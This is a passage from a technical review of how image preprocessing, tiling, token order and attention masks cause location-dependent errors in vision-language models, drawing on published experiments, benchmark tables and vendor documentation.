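| GQA | 63.3 | 64.1 | 57.9 | 62.5 |
| TextVQA | 61.3 | 61.8 | 58.4 | 60.7 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| ScienceQA | 71.6 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| VizWiz | 53.6 | 54.2 | 50.1 | 50.9 |

On ordinary images, dropping the padding raised scores on all six benchmarks, by about half a point on average, which is small enough for differences between training runs to matter. Both versions lost several points on most benchmarks when the images became longer, since the content then took up less of the encoder's input. Neither version crops, so the table shows the effect of padding compared with using the encoder's whole input for the picture, but not whether cropping is better or worse than padding.

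Overall accuracy on POPE would in any case be a poor measure of the effect of cropping. Half of the questions ask about objects that are absent, so "no" remains correct whatever the crop removes. If cropping removed the object in question from 4% of the images in the other half, and the model answered all of those questions wrongly, overall accuracy would fall by only 2 points. A more sensitive test would run the same weights with `do_pad` on and off and measure the share of present objects that the model finds, separately for objects inside and outside the central square.

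### Why a similarity of 0.997 can hide a missing object

The cat photograph from the first section is a milder case, since the two programs' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.9971. The user reports in *Image embeddings are different from the official OpenAI clip model* that OpenCLIP matched OpenAI's own code when loaded with the same weights, so only the Transformers version of CLIP differed.

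The user then kept the Transformers model but prepared the photograph with steps copied from OpenAI's pipeline. The first ten numbers of the vector now matched those from OpenAI's code to all four printed decimals. This shows that the difference came from the preprocessing and not from the weights. The user believed cropping was responsible, but the test doesn't quite prove this because the replacement steps also included resizing.

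According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Image Processors*, the library's centre-crop function adds padding when an image is smaller than the requested size. In *CLIPVisionModel Padding Problem*, a user reports that adding padding to an image changed CLIP's output considerably, although CLIP ignores padding according to documentation the user quotes. The reported change is consistent with how the encoder works, because its attention layers treat a blank patch like any other.

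A similarity of 0.997 was almost certainly harmless for the cat image, but an average of 0.997 over many images could hide serious failures. If 990 of 1,000 images have a similarity of 0.999 and the other ten have only 0.80, the average is still 0.997. Those ten might be the very wide photographs in which one program cuts off the main subject.

Even for a single image, CLIP similarity can stay high after an object has disappeared, because CLIP's vector summarises the whole picture. A small cup at the end of a long table contributes little to that vector, even if the user is asking about the cup.

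Benchmark averages can also hide the errors a crop causes, because gains elsewhere can cancel the loss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions concern an object that a crop removes. If accuracy on those 50 falls from 80% to 50%, the average drops by 1.5 points. But the crop also enlarges everything it keeps. If this raises accuracy on the other 950 questions by 1.6 points, the average barely changes, even though the model can no longer see the ends of the picture.

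### Real grey areas that look like padding

Padding preserves the whole image but can train a model to ignore part of it. In the test by Xu and colleagues described earlier, LLaVA-1.5 usually gave the colour of the central rectangle when asked about the grey area beside it.

Xu and colleagues report eight failure rates, one for each of the four sides in each of two groups of proportions. Seven are between 96.7% and 100%, and the eighth, for the left side in one group, is 87.1%. A failure this regular is easy to exploit. They describe it as a possible attack, since someone could place real content in an area that the model has learned to skip. In ordinary use, the failure is most likely to affect screenshots or slides with a plain grey panel along one side.

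The proposed explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 mistakes the grey background for padding. This is plausible because the model saw margins of exactly this colour throughout training, and no training answer would have referred to them. But the experiment did not test other background colours. A model might also name the rectangle's colour on an orange background, because it treats any background as empty space and describes only the rectangle. If the failure rate stayed near 100% with orange, padding would not be the explanation, whereas a sharp fall would strongly support it.

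The same comparison could show how close a colour must be to the padding colour for the model to ignore it. A photograph of a grey wall has noise and shadows, so few of its patches exactly match the padding colour. The results on uniform grey therefore probably overstate the risk for photographs, though not for computer graphics.

### Counting shapes with GPT-4V

Xu and colleagues' counting experiment on GPT-4V, mentioned in the first section, dates from March 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the results don't show how its current systems count. The study is still a useful example of how much outsiders can work out about a hidden preprocessing step.

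The test images contained four identical shapes, which the researchers moved to different positions. They used circles, triangles and squares in red, green and white, and sent each image 15 times, because GPT-4V's answers varied. Its answers to the question of how many shapes there were had this distribution:

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 66.1% |
| 5 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 10.2% |
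| 8 | 5.2% |
| 16 | 1.9% |

The average answer was 4.5. Answers of 8 and 16 made up 7% of the total but accounted for nearly 90% of the excess over 4. They also produced the pattern on the map. The average was highest when the shapes were in the central square of 256 by 256 pixels, lower in the squares at the middle of each side, and closest to 4 in the corners.

OpenAI's documentation at the time described a high-resolution mode that sent GPT-4V an overview image plus tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The number of tiles across was the image's width divided by 512, rounded up. Xu and colleagues inferred that the tiles overlap when the width isn't a multiple of 512. For example, a three-by-three grid of 256-pixel squares is 768 pixels on a side, so it gets two tiles in each direction. Together, two tiles are 1,024 pixels wide, which is 256 more than the image. If one tile starts at the left border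 and the other ends at the right border, they share columns 256 to 512. The same happens with the rows.

Each corner square then lies in one tile, each square at the middle of a side lies in two, and the central square lies in all four. A model that adds up what it finds in each tile would count 4 shapes in a corner square, 8 in a square at the middle of a side, and 16 in the central square, which are the numbers Xu and colleagues observed.

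The width of the zones is the best evidence that the tiles overlap. If the tiles met without overlapping, a seam would affect only the shapes it cuts, so the zone of wrong counts would be only as wide as a shape. An overlap also explains the map's symmetry, whereas tiles that start at the left border, with padding after the end of the image, would put the seam at column 512 and make the map lopsided.

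The overlap explains the frequency of the errors less well. If GPT-4V always added up the counts from the tiles and the shapes appeared equally often in each of the nine squares, 44% of the answers would be 8 and 11% would be 16. The observed shares are about an eighth and a sixth of those figures. Most of the time, then, the model either recognised the duplicates or relied on the overview image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the doubling doesn't dominate and suggest that training also affects the answers. The overlap also doesn't explain the answers of 3 and 5, which were almost four times as common as answers of 8 and 16 and look like ordinary counting mistakes.

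To test the idea, Xu and colleagues resized one picture of several shapes to many different resolutions and asked for the count 30 times at each. The answers fell into three phases:

- At the lowest resolutions, where a single tile would cover the picture, most answers were correct. The answers still changed with resolution in this range. If GPT-4V enlarged small pictures to 512 pixels, they should all have looked much the same to it, so Xu and colleagues suspect that it padded them instead.
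- At intermediate resolutions, the most common answer was 12. They suggest that GPT-4V counted incomplete circles in each tile.
- At higher resolutions, the answers were a mixture of 9, 12 and 16. They attribute the 16 to overlapping tiles.

Resizing doesn't change the number of shapes, so the sudden changes support the general idea that image size alters the tiling, but they don't show that overlap is the cause. For example, if an image had nine shapes in three rows of three, one in each 256-pixel square, a model using overlapping tiles would count the four corner shapes once, the four side shapes twice and the central shape four times, for a total of 16. Two-by-two tiles without overlap would also give 16 if the model counted every fragment, because the seams would cut the side shapes into halves and the central shape into quarters.

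Xu and colleagues leave many details of these results unexplained, and their explanation of the 12 is a guess. Only OpenAI could have settled the matter, by stating where the tiles begin and end.

### How the vendors describe their image handling

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish developer guides that explain how image size affects cost and quality. The figures below come from the 2025 versions of those guides and illustrate the kinds of rule in use. The rules differ between models, and all three companies have released new models since then, so the figures may differ from those in a current model's documentation.

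OpenAI's guide described a `detail` setting for developers. With `low`, GPT-4o received a single small version of the image. With `high`, the software first shrank the image to fit within a square of 2,048 pixels, then scaled it so that the shorter side measured 768 pixels, and counted how many 512-pixel tiles would cover it. The example photograph becomes 1,365 by 768 pixels and needs three by two tiles. Some smaller OpenAI models instead used 32-pixel patches, with a maximum of 1,536 per image. The guide described no tiles for these models, which shrink the same photograph to about 1,650 by 928 pixels.

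If GPT-4V already scaled the shorter side of images to 768 pixels at the time of the GPT-4V experiment, every large square image sent in high-resolution mode became 768 pixels wide before tiling. The 256-pixel excess would then have occurred with all of these images, whatever their original size.

Google's guide for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 also described tiles. An image counted as 258 tokens if both sides were at most 384 pixels. The software cut and scaled larger images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels, each counted as 258 tokens. By the guide's rough formula, each tile covered a square of the original image with sides two thirds as long as the image's shorter side. The example photograph again needs three by two tiles. With Gemini 3, in late 2025, Google introduced the `media_resolution` setting, which lets developers choose how many tokens an image may use.

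Under both companies' rules, a tile's side is two thirds of the image's shorter side, so the shorter side is one and a half tiles long. The second row of tiles must therefore overlap the first, extend into padding or contain a stretched part of the image. The guides gave the number of tiles but not which of these happens. An object just below the middle of the image would appear twice if the rows overlap and once otherwise.

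Anthropic's guide described resizing images without splitting them into tiles. The software shrank an image, keeping its proportions, if its longer side exceeded 1,568 pixels or if it would use more than about 1,600 tokens. An image's token count was roughly its area in pixels divided by 750. Under this rule, the example photograph shrinks to about 1,456 by 819 pixels. The service rejected images larger than 8,000 pixels on a side, and the guide warned that images below 200 pixels on a side could reduce accuracy.

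Resizing matters most when a model must return coordinates, for example to click a button in a screenshot. Suppose the button is in the middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide, at column 960. If the service shrinks the screenshot to 1,456 pixels wide, the model may correctly place the button at column 728 of the smaller image. A program that uses that column on the full-size screen clicks 232 pixels too far left. The error is zero at the left border and grows towards the right, so measured accuracy would depend on location even though the model found every button.

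Anthropic advised developers whose programs send screenshots to its models to shrink the images to roughly 1,024 by 768 pixels first, then convert the model's coordinates back to the screen's size. Google avoided part of the problem by training Gemini to give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. The program converts each coordinate to pixels by multiplying it by the image's real width or height and dividing by 1,000. This works as long as the scale refers to the whole image and the developer reads the numbers in the right order, since Gemini's boxes list the vertical coordinate first.

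### What outsiders can test

Developers can check some of this documentation through the API, because the services report how many input tokens each request used. Under the rule for GPT-4o, an image 768 pixels high and 1,024 wide needs four tiles, and an image one pixel wider needs six. A developer could find this threshold by widening a blank image in small steps until the token count jumps, without relying on the model's answers.

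The token count is limited evidence because it may follow a billing formula that no longer matches the computation inside the model. It also can't show whether the tiles overlap, whether the encoder lets them exchange information, or which method the software uses to shrink the image. Chat applications add another unknown because they may resize a picture before it reaches the model, and some models can crop and enlarge parts of an image before they answer. A vendor can change any of these steps without renaming the model, so two runs of the same test a month apart may not be comparable.

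A well-controlled test of a closed system can still show that accuracy depends on location for a given model, date, image size and setting. To link this to tiling, the experimenter has to predict from the documentation, before testing, where a seam should fall. They then move an object across the predicted seam and repeat the test with a wider image that should put the seam somewhere else. If the errors move with the predicted seam while the object stays the same size, tiling is a likely cause.

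Even then, the result wouldn't show how tiling causes the errors. The encoder may be unable to combine the two halves of the object, or the language model may receive both halves and misread their order. Researchers can change either component separately in an open model, but a closed model would give nearly the same answers in both cases. A test that finds no weak zone is also hard to interpret, because the service might not use tiles, or training might have made its model robust to them.

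## Studies that trace location errors to token order or causal attention

The language model can fail to use information about an object even when the encoder receives the object whole and represents it well. Some researchers argue that location errors arise mainly in the language model, but they disagree about why. One group attributes the errors to the distance between image tokens and the question, and another attributes them to the causal mask. If either is right, a model's accuracy could vary with an object's location even when its preprocessing is not at fault.

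### Reversing the order of the image tokens

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained two models with the LLaVA recipe. One received the image tokens in raster order and the other in reverse, from the bottom right of the image to the top left. In both models, the question followed the image. To save computation, the second training stage ran for only 20,000 steps and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

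The test used 3,000 labelled objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each object was cut out along its bounding box and pasted onto a plain grey background, the average colour of the photographs in ImageNet. Each object appeared at 144 positions in a 12-by-12 grid, giving 432,000 pictures. Each model was asked whether the object was in the picture.

The raster-order model did better than the reversed model when the object was low in the picture, and worse when it was high. In the top-left position, the raster-order model found 1,013 of the 3,000 objects and the reversed model found 1,226. In the third position of the tenth row, near the bottom, the raster-order model found 1,563 objects and the reversed model found 1,419.

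This is strong evidence because the two models had the same encoder, training data and test pictures. A centre crop would remove the same positions for both, and any encoder bias toward the centre would affect both. Even a bias learned from photographs, such as a tendency to predict people in the lower half, should stay in the same part of the picture. An effect that moves to the other end when the token order is reversed must come from the order. Comparing finished models can't establish this because they differ in many ways at once.

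Xing and colleagues report only one training run for each order, and both runs were shorter than usual. They call the errors hallucinations, which usually means claims about things that aren't there, but the object was always present in this test, so every error was a denial. A model that answers "yes" more readily would score higher everywhere. This could explain why one map is higher overall than the other, but not why their strong regions are at opposite ends.

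### How distance could cause the reversal

Xing and colleagues attribute the result to long-term decay in RoPE. They argue that the model makes less use of the image tokens farthest from the question, which come from the top of the picture in raster order and the bottom in reverse order.

They support this by measuring attention in LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 image–question pairs from POPE. The average attention from question tokens to each image token declined from the lower right of the picture to the upper left. This decline did not appear without RoPE. However, they measured only the first layer of the language model, and later layers can distribute attention quite differently.

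The reversal also changes how much context each image token receives, as well as its distance from the question. In both orders, the causal mask gives the tokens closest to the question the most context from the rest of the image, so either their closeness or their extra context could produce the maps. Xing and colleagues could have separated the two effects by reversing only the position numbers that RoPE uses and leaving the mask in raster order.

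### Numbering the tokens in rings

The proposed remedy, concentric causal attention, changes both the position numbers and the mask. It gives all image tokens in a square ring the same number, counting from the border to the centre. A 24-by-24 grid has 12 rings, so the farthest image token is 12 places from the first word of the question instead of 576.

Under the new mask, a token can attend to its own ring and to all rings outside it. The 92 tokens along the border can attend only to one another, while the four in the centre can attend to all 576. This removes the difference between top and bottom but introduces one between border and centre. The new difference may well be an advantage for photographs with the subject in the middle.

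The new model did better on most benchmarks. Its accuracy on POPE rose from 81.4% to 86.9% with COCO pictures, and by 7 to 8 points with two other picture collections. Xing and colleagues took the baseline scores from another paper, though, so differences in how the two teams ran the test may account for part of the gain. The share of long captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 46.2% to 43.0%, while the model still named about as many of the objects that were there. Among the general benchmarks, only the TextVQA score fell, from 58.2 to 57.8.

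None of these scores shows whether accuracy became more even across the picture. Xing and colleagues don't report the concentric model's results on the 144-position test, which would have been the most direct check of their explanation.

### Whether attention declines steadily with distance

The decay argument depends on the values of the queries and keys. If every pair of coordinates in the RoPE formula from the first section has the same weight, and the query and key point in the same direction before rotation, the score is a sum of cosines, one for each pair. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has 64 pairs per attention head, so the score is at most 64. It is about 62 at a distance of one place, 38 at 24 places, 18 at 288 and 15 at 576.

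*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) interprets this sum as a measure of how much more attention a token gives to a similar token than to a random one, a preference that weakens with distance. *Beyond Real* (2025) likewise describes attention under RoPE as decreasing with distance on average. So attention does decay with distance when queries and keys are well matched.

But the shape of the decline doesn't match the map very well. The sum falls by about 20 from the bottom row of a 24-by-24 grid to the middle, but by only about 3 from the middle to the top. Accuracy should therefore change most in the lower half of the picture. In the raster-order model of Xing and colleagues, the count in the left-hand column rose from 1,013 to 1,360 over the top three rows, then fell to 1,196 in the bottom row, which is nearest the question. Decay may contribute to the difference between the two models,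 but something else must also affect each map.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) disputes that RoPE generally makes attention scores decay with token distance. The Decay appeared when queries and keys were constant and perfectly aligned, but there was no clear decay with random vectors. Trained models lie somewhere between these cases, depending on their training.

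A mathematical bound doesn't settle the question either. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, cite a limit on the size of the attention score *q*ᵀ*Rk* at distance *m*:

|*q*ᵀ*Rk*| ≤ *C* Σⱼ |Σₗ₌₁…ⱼ exp(*i*θₗ*m*)|

Here *C* depends on the vectors, and the right-hand side tends to shrink as *m* grows. They conclude that attention must decay, but the formula gives only an upper bound, so a score far below the bound can rise while the bound falls.

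Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *HoPE*, trained small text-only models with 125 million parameters on sequences of 512 tokens, using RoPE and two other ways of encoding position. They then measured how attention varied with position. For each test, they filled the sequence with copies of one random token, so that only position could affect the attention scores, and averaged the scores over all layers and heads. Attention fell over short distances but rose again towards the start of the sequence, forming a U-shaped curve.

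They traced much of this curve to the coordinate pairs that rotate between half a turn and a full turn over the training length. If a multimodal model had a similar curve, and the image filled most of the sequence, the model would attend more to the top and bottom of the picture than to the middle. On an accuracy map, that could look like a fault along a horizontal seam. The result shows that decay need not be steady, but it comes from small models without images, so it doesn't predict the curve in LLaVA.

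*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the rise at the start. Every later token can attend to the earliest ones, and each layer passes their information on again, so their influence grows with the number of layers. RoPE instead favours nearby tokens, but its effect in each layer is small. The balance between the two effects depends partly on how fast RoPE rotates its vectors, since faster rotation strengthens this preference. Two models that both use RoPE could therefore favour opposite ends of a picture.

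### One matching picture among nine

*Beyond the Vision Encoder*, revised in February 2026, tests newer models and rejects the decay explanation. The researchers took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION, a large collection of web images. They placed each picture in a three-by-three grid with eight unrelated ones, once in each cell, which made 90,000 composites of 840 by 840 pixels. They then asked the models whether any of the nine pictures matched the caption. As in the test by Xing and colleagues, the right answer was always "yes".

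| Model | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n | 91.6%, centre | 86.8%, bottom left |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 77.8%, top middle | 65.9%, centre and bottom left |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.0%, top right | 81.8%, centre |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.2%, top right | 68.0%, bottom left |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.2%, bottom left | 80.0%, top middle |

In Gemma3n, LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen3-VL, the top row beat the bottom row in every column. Only Qwen2.5-VL was better at the bottom in every column, and its differences were small. If distance from the question were the main cause of location errors, the bottom row should be best, so these results are good evidence that decay doesn't explain the errors in general. Decay may still have mattered in the models that Xing and colleagues trained.

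The direction can even change within one model family. Rizzoli and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-v1.6, was least accurate at naming shapes in the top corners. The tasks were very different, and the language models may have been too, but a fixed preference for late tokens would have appeared in both tests.

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-VL on composites of different resolutions. A larger image produces more tokens, so under the decay account, performance at distant positions should drop further as resolution increases. Instead, the pattern stayed much the same, and performance at distant positions was somewhat worse at low resolution than at high.

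Qwen2.5-VL is a poor choice for this test because it gives each image token separate row and column numbers instead of numbering all the tokens in a single sequence. The question's numbering then continues from the highest row or column number. An 840-pixel composite becomes 30 by 30 tokens, so no image token is more than about 30 places from the start of the question by row or by column. With raster numbering, the distance could be 900. A version of LLaVA that accepts several resolutions without tiling would be a harder test for the decay account.

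### The case for clearing the encoder

After setting RoPE aside, *Beyond the Vision Encoder* reports two tests meant to rule out the earlier stages. The first tests which parts of the composite affect the answer. The researchers randomly chose 20 matching pictures for each of the nine cells, which gave 180 composites. They divided each composite into 400 small squares, covered one square at a time with white, and recorded how much the model's score for its answer changed. In the maps they show, the matching picture had the greatest effect whichever cell it was in.

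This shows that information from the right region reaches the answer, but not that equally good information reaches it from every cell. For most models the gaps between cells were under ten percentage points, and a heat map from 20 pictures per cell could easily miss a weakness of that size. The test also measures the whole model's output, so it can't assess the encoder on its own.

The second test does look at the encoder's output. The researchers pasted each of 1,000 pictures onto a white background, once in each cell, and calculated the cosine similarity between the projected visual features and the language model's embeddings of the caption. The average similarity barely changed between cells. Models with higher similarities, such as Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3n and InternVL3, also tended to be more accurate and more stable in the main test than models with lower similarities, such as LLaVA-v1.6.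 But five models are too few to show that one causes the other.

Stable similarity is weak evidence that the encoder doesn't cause the errors. The formula compares one vector for the picture with one for the caption, and the paper doesn't say how the image tokens are combined into one vector. If that vector is their average, about eight ninths of it comes from blank background, so the other tokens could change noticeably without changing the similarity much. A language model may also use features that aren't close to its word embeddings, since training doesn't require them to be.

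*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) uses a stricter design. It moves one segment of an image over a background in CLIP's average colour and measures how often the model retrieves the right match. A small change in similarity affects this measure if it ranks a wrong caption above the right one.

Chew and colleagues, however, tested CLIP-type encoders with no language model attached and found lower accuracy away from the centre. The two findings are compatible if the patch tokens keep information that CLIP's summary vector loses. Object size also matters, since the objects in GRID were one, three or five patches wide, while each picture in the composites filled a third of the width. An encoder could handle the large pictures well everywhere and still miss small objects near the border.

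### From the causal mask to a remedy

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* attributes the errors to a mismatch between attention in the vision encoder and in the language model. The encoder lets every image token attend to the whole image, but the language model's causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the early tokens gradually lose access to the rest of the image. The paper reaches this conclusion by ruling out other causes, but the causes it considers don't include preprocessing or biases learned from training images.

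The results also don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which the top row should be the weakest because tokens at the top left have the least context in the language model. The top row had the highest average accuracy in four of the five models, though only narrowly in InternVL3. The mask could still explain this if early tokens gain influence from layer to layer, as *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* argues, and that influence outweighs their lack of context. The mask would then favour the top of the picture for a reason almost opposite to the one the researchers propose.

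Their remedy, Adaptive Global Context Injection (AGCI), leaves the mask and the position numbers alone. It calculates the average *g* of all image tokens and adds some of it to each token before the language model processes them:

*v*ᵢ′ = *v*ᵢ + λ(1 − *w*ᵢ)*g*

Here *v*ᵢ is the original token and *w*ᵢ is its cosine similarity to the average. Tokens less similar to the average receive more of it. The constant λ controls the overall strength and was 0.3 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 0.5 for the other models. Because the average covers the whole image, even the first token now carries some information about later ones. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 10,000 examples from LLaVA's training data to adapt it to the changed tokens.

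In the table below, the variance measures how much accuracy differs between the nine cells, in squared percentage points.

| Model | Average accuracy, before | Average accuracy, after | Variance, before | Variance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n | 89.3% | 97.1% | 2.39 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 70.8% | 80.8% | 14.93 | 8.05 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.0% | 85.5% | 2.82 | 2.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5% | 78.4% | 5.98 | 3.45 |
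| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 89.6% | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.1% | 86.1% | 0.95 | 0.12 |

(The paper prints an average of 87.44% for Qwen3-VL after the change, but the values for its nine cells average 78.4%.)

Accuracy improved in every model and varied less between cells in all but Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where the variance was already tiny. But much of the improvement has little to do with location. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model gained 16 points although its accuracy had hardly varied between cells. A smaller variance also doesn't always mean that location errors were fixed, because accuracy can't vary much between cells when a model is right 97% of the time.

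The fine-tuning makes the gains hard to interpret. Since the right answer is always "yes", any training that makes a model say "yes" more often will raise its score in every cell. The researchers don't report results for a model with the same fine-tuning but without the added average. They also don't include composites in which all nine pictures are wrong, so the probe can't show whether the model became better at matching or just more likely to say "yes".

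Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 77.7 to 82.7 on TextVQA but fell from 71.1 to 69.4 on HallusionBench, which tests how well models reason about images and whether they make false claims about them. Gemma3n also lost three points on HallusionBench.

The team also trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with AGCI and compared it with concentric causal attention. The two scored 87.0% and 86.9% on POPE with COCO pictures. Concentric causal attention shortens distances and changes the mask, while AGCI does neither, so a gain on POPE is weak evidence about whether decay or the mask caused the original problem. A more direct test would be to let image tokens attend to one another freely inside the language model, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether accuracy becomes more even across the image.

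### Attention to a blank image

A year earlier, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) had disputed the decay account in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration*, measuring attention instead of accuracy. They gave three models a blank white image and asked for a detailed description. They reasoned that a model should spread its attention evenly over an image with no content. In LLaVA-1.5, attention rose in raster order towards the bottom right, as Xing and colleagues had found. In mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT, attention peaked elsewhere, with no obvious pattern.

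Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that a fixed reordering of tokens may suit LLaVA-1.5 and fail on other models. Their simpler method, which needs no training, measures each model's attention to a blank image and corrects for it. If a token position receives twice the average attention in the blank image, the method halves the attention to that position in every later image. Their second method adds a small trainable module to two layers of the language model. To train it, they pasted cut-out objects at different places on a white background and rewarded similar representations of the same object regardless of its position.

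Because of the encoder's position embeddings, the identical white patches of a blank image don't produce identical tokens. An uneven attention map can therefore begin in the encoder, so testing with a blank image doesn't show which stage is responsible.

Correcting with a blank image also assumes that the distortion is the same for every question. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly, although its method can apply the correction partially. The accuracy maps by Rizzoli and colleagues are evidence against it, since LLaVA-NeXT's weak regions moved when the question was about an object's surface instead of its shape.

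More attention to the image doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, either. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compared a model's attention to the image when it named objects that were there and when it named objects that weren't. In the layers where attention to the image was strongest, it was about equally strong in both cases, and it focused on specific regions in both.

*HaloProbe* (2026) found that real objects received more image attention than hallucinated ones on average across all mentions. Among mentions at the same point in the answer, however, hallucinated objects often received as much or more. Most of the apparent gap came from whether a mention was the first or a repeat. Attention maps can suggest where to look for a location error, but showing that one exists requires testing the model's answers at controlled positions.

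### Later work on position encoding

Several later papers start from the decay account, though few measure accuracy by location. *MCA-LLaVA* accepts Xing and colleagues' diagnosis but replaces distance along the sequence with Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between two points.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing for location effects in *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*. In the 2025 version of the paper, they sorted LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations by token position and found more early in the image sequence. Their method, which adjusts the token positions, reduced the total and spread the errors more evenly. This fits the map from Xing and colleagues, but both studies concern the same model family, so the result doesn't answer the objection that other models behave differently.

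In *C²RoPE*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-3D, which answers questions about rooms from several views. Attention from the question was concentrated on the lower right of the image, while the words of the answer also attended strongly to the first image tokens. They describe these first tokens as attention sinks, which absorb attention not needed elsewhere. This pattern resembles the U-shaped curve in text models more than a steady decline. Their method adds row and column coordinates to each token's usual position number and bases the causal mask on distance from the image's centre. It raised exact-match accuracy on ScanQA, a set of questions about indoor scenes, from 27.0% to 31.3%, but the paper does not break accuracy down by location.

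In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept decay as one cause of hallucination and add a second, which is that the model gives too much attention to tokens with little information, such as punctuation and plain background. They change the causal mask during generation so that the surplus attention goes to empty slots. Their evidence for decay is that attention to the image falls as the answer gets longer, so it concerns the distance to the image as a whole.

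Chen, Ni and colleagues studied the same kind of distance by putting more and more text between an image and the question. Attention to the image dropped sharply, partly because it was spread over more tokens. Their method keeps the distance that RoPE uses between text and image constant. It raised average accuracy by 4.1% when the context was long and left results on short prompts about the same. Distance may therefore matter over long stretches of text but have little effect within one image, where even the farthest token is only a few hundred places away.

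A left-right bias is even harder to attribute to decay, because neighbouring columns are one place apart in raster order. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* reports an average bias of 393.5 characters towards the left picture in a pair for InternVL3-8B, but only 3.3 for GPT-5 Nano. Asking for the answer in a fixed format made balanced descriptions more common, especially in closed models. Since the bias changes with the answer format, it probably has more to do with how the model writes than with what it receives from the encoder.

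### How these studies handled preprocessing

Most of these experiments changed something inside the language model or moved an object. None of the studies in the table compared cropping with padding, or tiles with native-resolution encoding, on the same model.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Token order and object position | Encoder input of 336 × 336 pixels; size of the grey template and method of resizing not stated |
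| *Beyond the Vision Encoder* | Cell of the matching picture | Composites of 840 × 840 pixels; resizing and tiling not described; resolution varied for Qwen2.5-VL only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model that received the blank image | Not varied within a model |
| Chen, Ni and colleagues | Amount of text between image and question | Encoder that accepts different resolutions; not varied as a cause |
| Ye and colleagues | Position numbers and mask | Not varied |
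| Tang and colleagues | Mask during generation | Not varied |

Xing and colleagues kept preprocessing fixed, which is enough for their main comparison because any loss of pixels should affect both token orders alike. Preprocessing could still have shaped features the two maps share, such as the low counts in their bottom rows. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, each model's software prepares the same 840-pixel composite by its own rules, so differences between models may come from preprocessing as well as from their language models.

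## Checking those studies for preprocessing effects

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* and the token-reversal experiment both give accuracy for each cell, so part of the preprocessing question can be answered without rerunning the models. The averages and splits below are calculated from the published figures, and neither team has reported or checked them.

### Where seams would cross the composites

The composites in *Beyond the Vision Encoder* are 840 by 840 pixels and hold nine pictures, each in a cell 280 pixels wide. By default, both InternVL3 and LLaVA-v1.6 would cut a square of this size into two-by-two tiles. InternVL3 would first enlarge it to 896 pixels, while LLaVA-v1.6 would shrink it to 672. In both cases the seams run along column 420 and row 420 of the composite, which has the following effect on the pictures:

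- The four corner pictures each lie whole inside one tile.
- One seam cuts each of the four side pictures (top, bottom, left and right) in half.
- Both seams cross the centre picture and cut it into quarters.

If seams cause errors, accuracy should be highest in the corners, lower at the sides and lowest in the centre. The overview image, which has no seams, would reduce these differences.

The paper doesn't confirm this tiling. Its appendix lists LLaMA-Factory as the fine-tuning library but gives no settings for image preparation. Users can limit InternVL3 to a single tile. If that was done here, the composites had no seams and the calculation below doesn't apply to that model.

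### Corners, sides and centre

*From Bias to Balance* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, also tested Gemma 3 and a second LLaVA-NeXT model. Its "LLaVA-v1.6" is LLaVA-NeXT with the language model Mistral-7B, and its "LLaVA-NeXT" is the version with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). Both follow the same tiling rule. The Qwen and Gemma models don't use tiles by default.

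| Model | Expected tiles | Corners | Sides | Centre | Corners minus centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 2 × 2 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 81.8% | +3.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2 × 2 | 70.5% | 72.4% | 65.9% | +4.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2 × 2 | 63.0% | 65.6% | 69.8% | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 82.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 82.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 72.8% | 72.3% | 71.8% | +1.0 |
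| Gemma3n | None | 88.3% | 89.7% | 91.6% | −3.3 |
| Gemma 3 | None | 81.0% | 82.5% | 84.4% | −3.5 |

InternVL3's results fit the seam prediction. Its accuracy is highest at the corners, lower at the sides and lowest in the centre, and with 10,000 composites per cell, the sampling error of each cell is only about 0.4 points. The three Qwen models show the same order even though they don't split images into tiles, but the gaps between their accuracies at these positions are a point or less.

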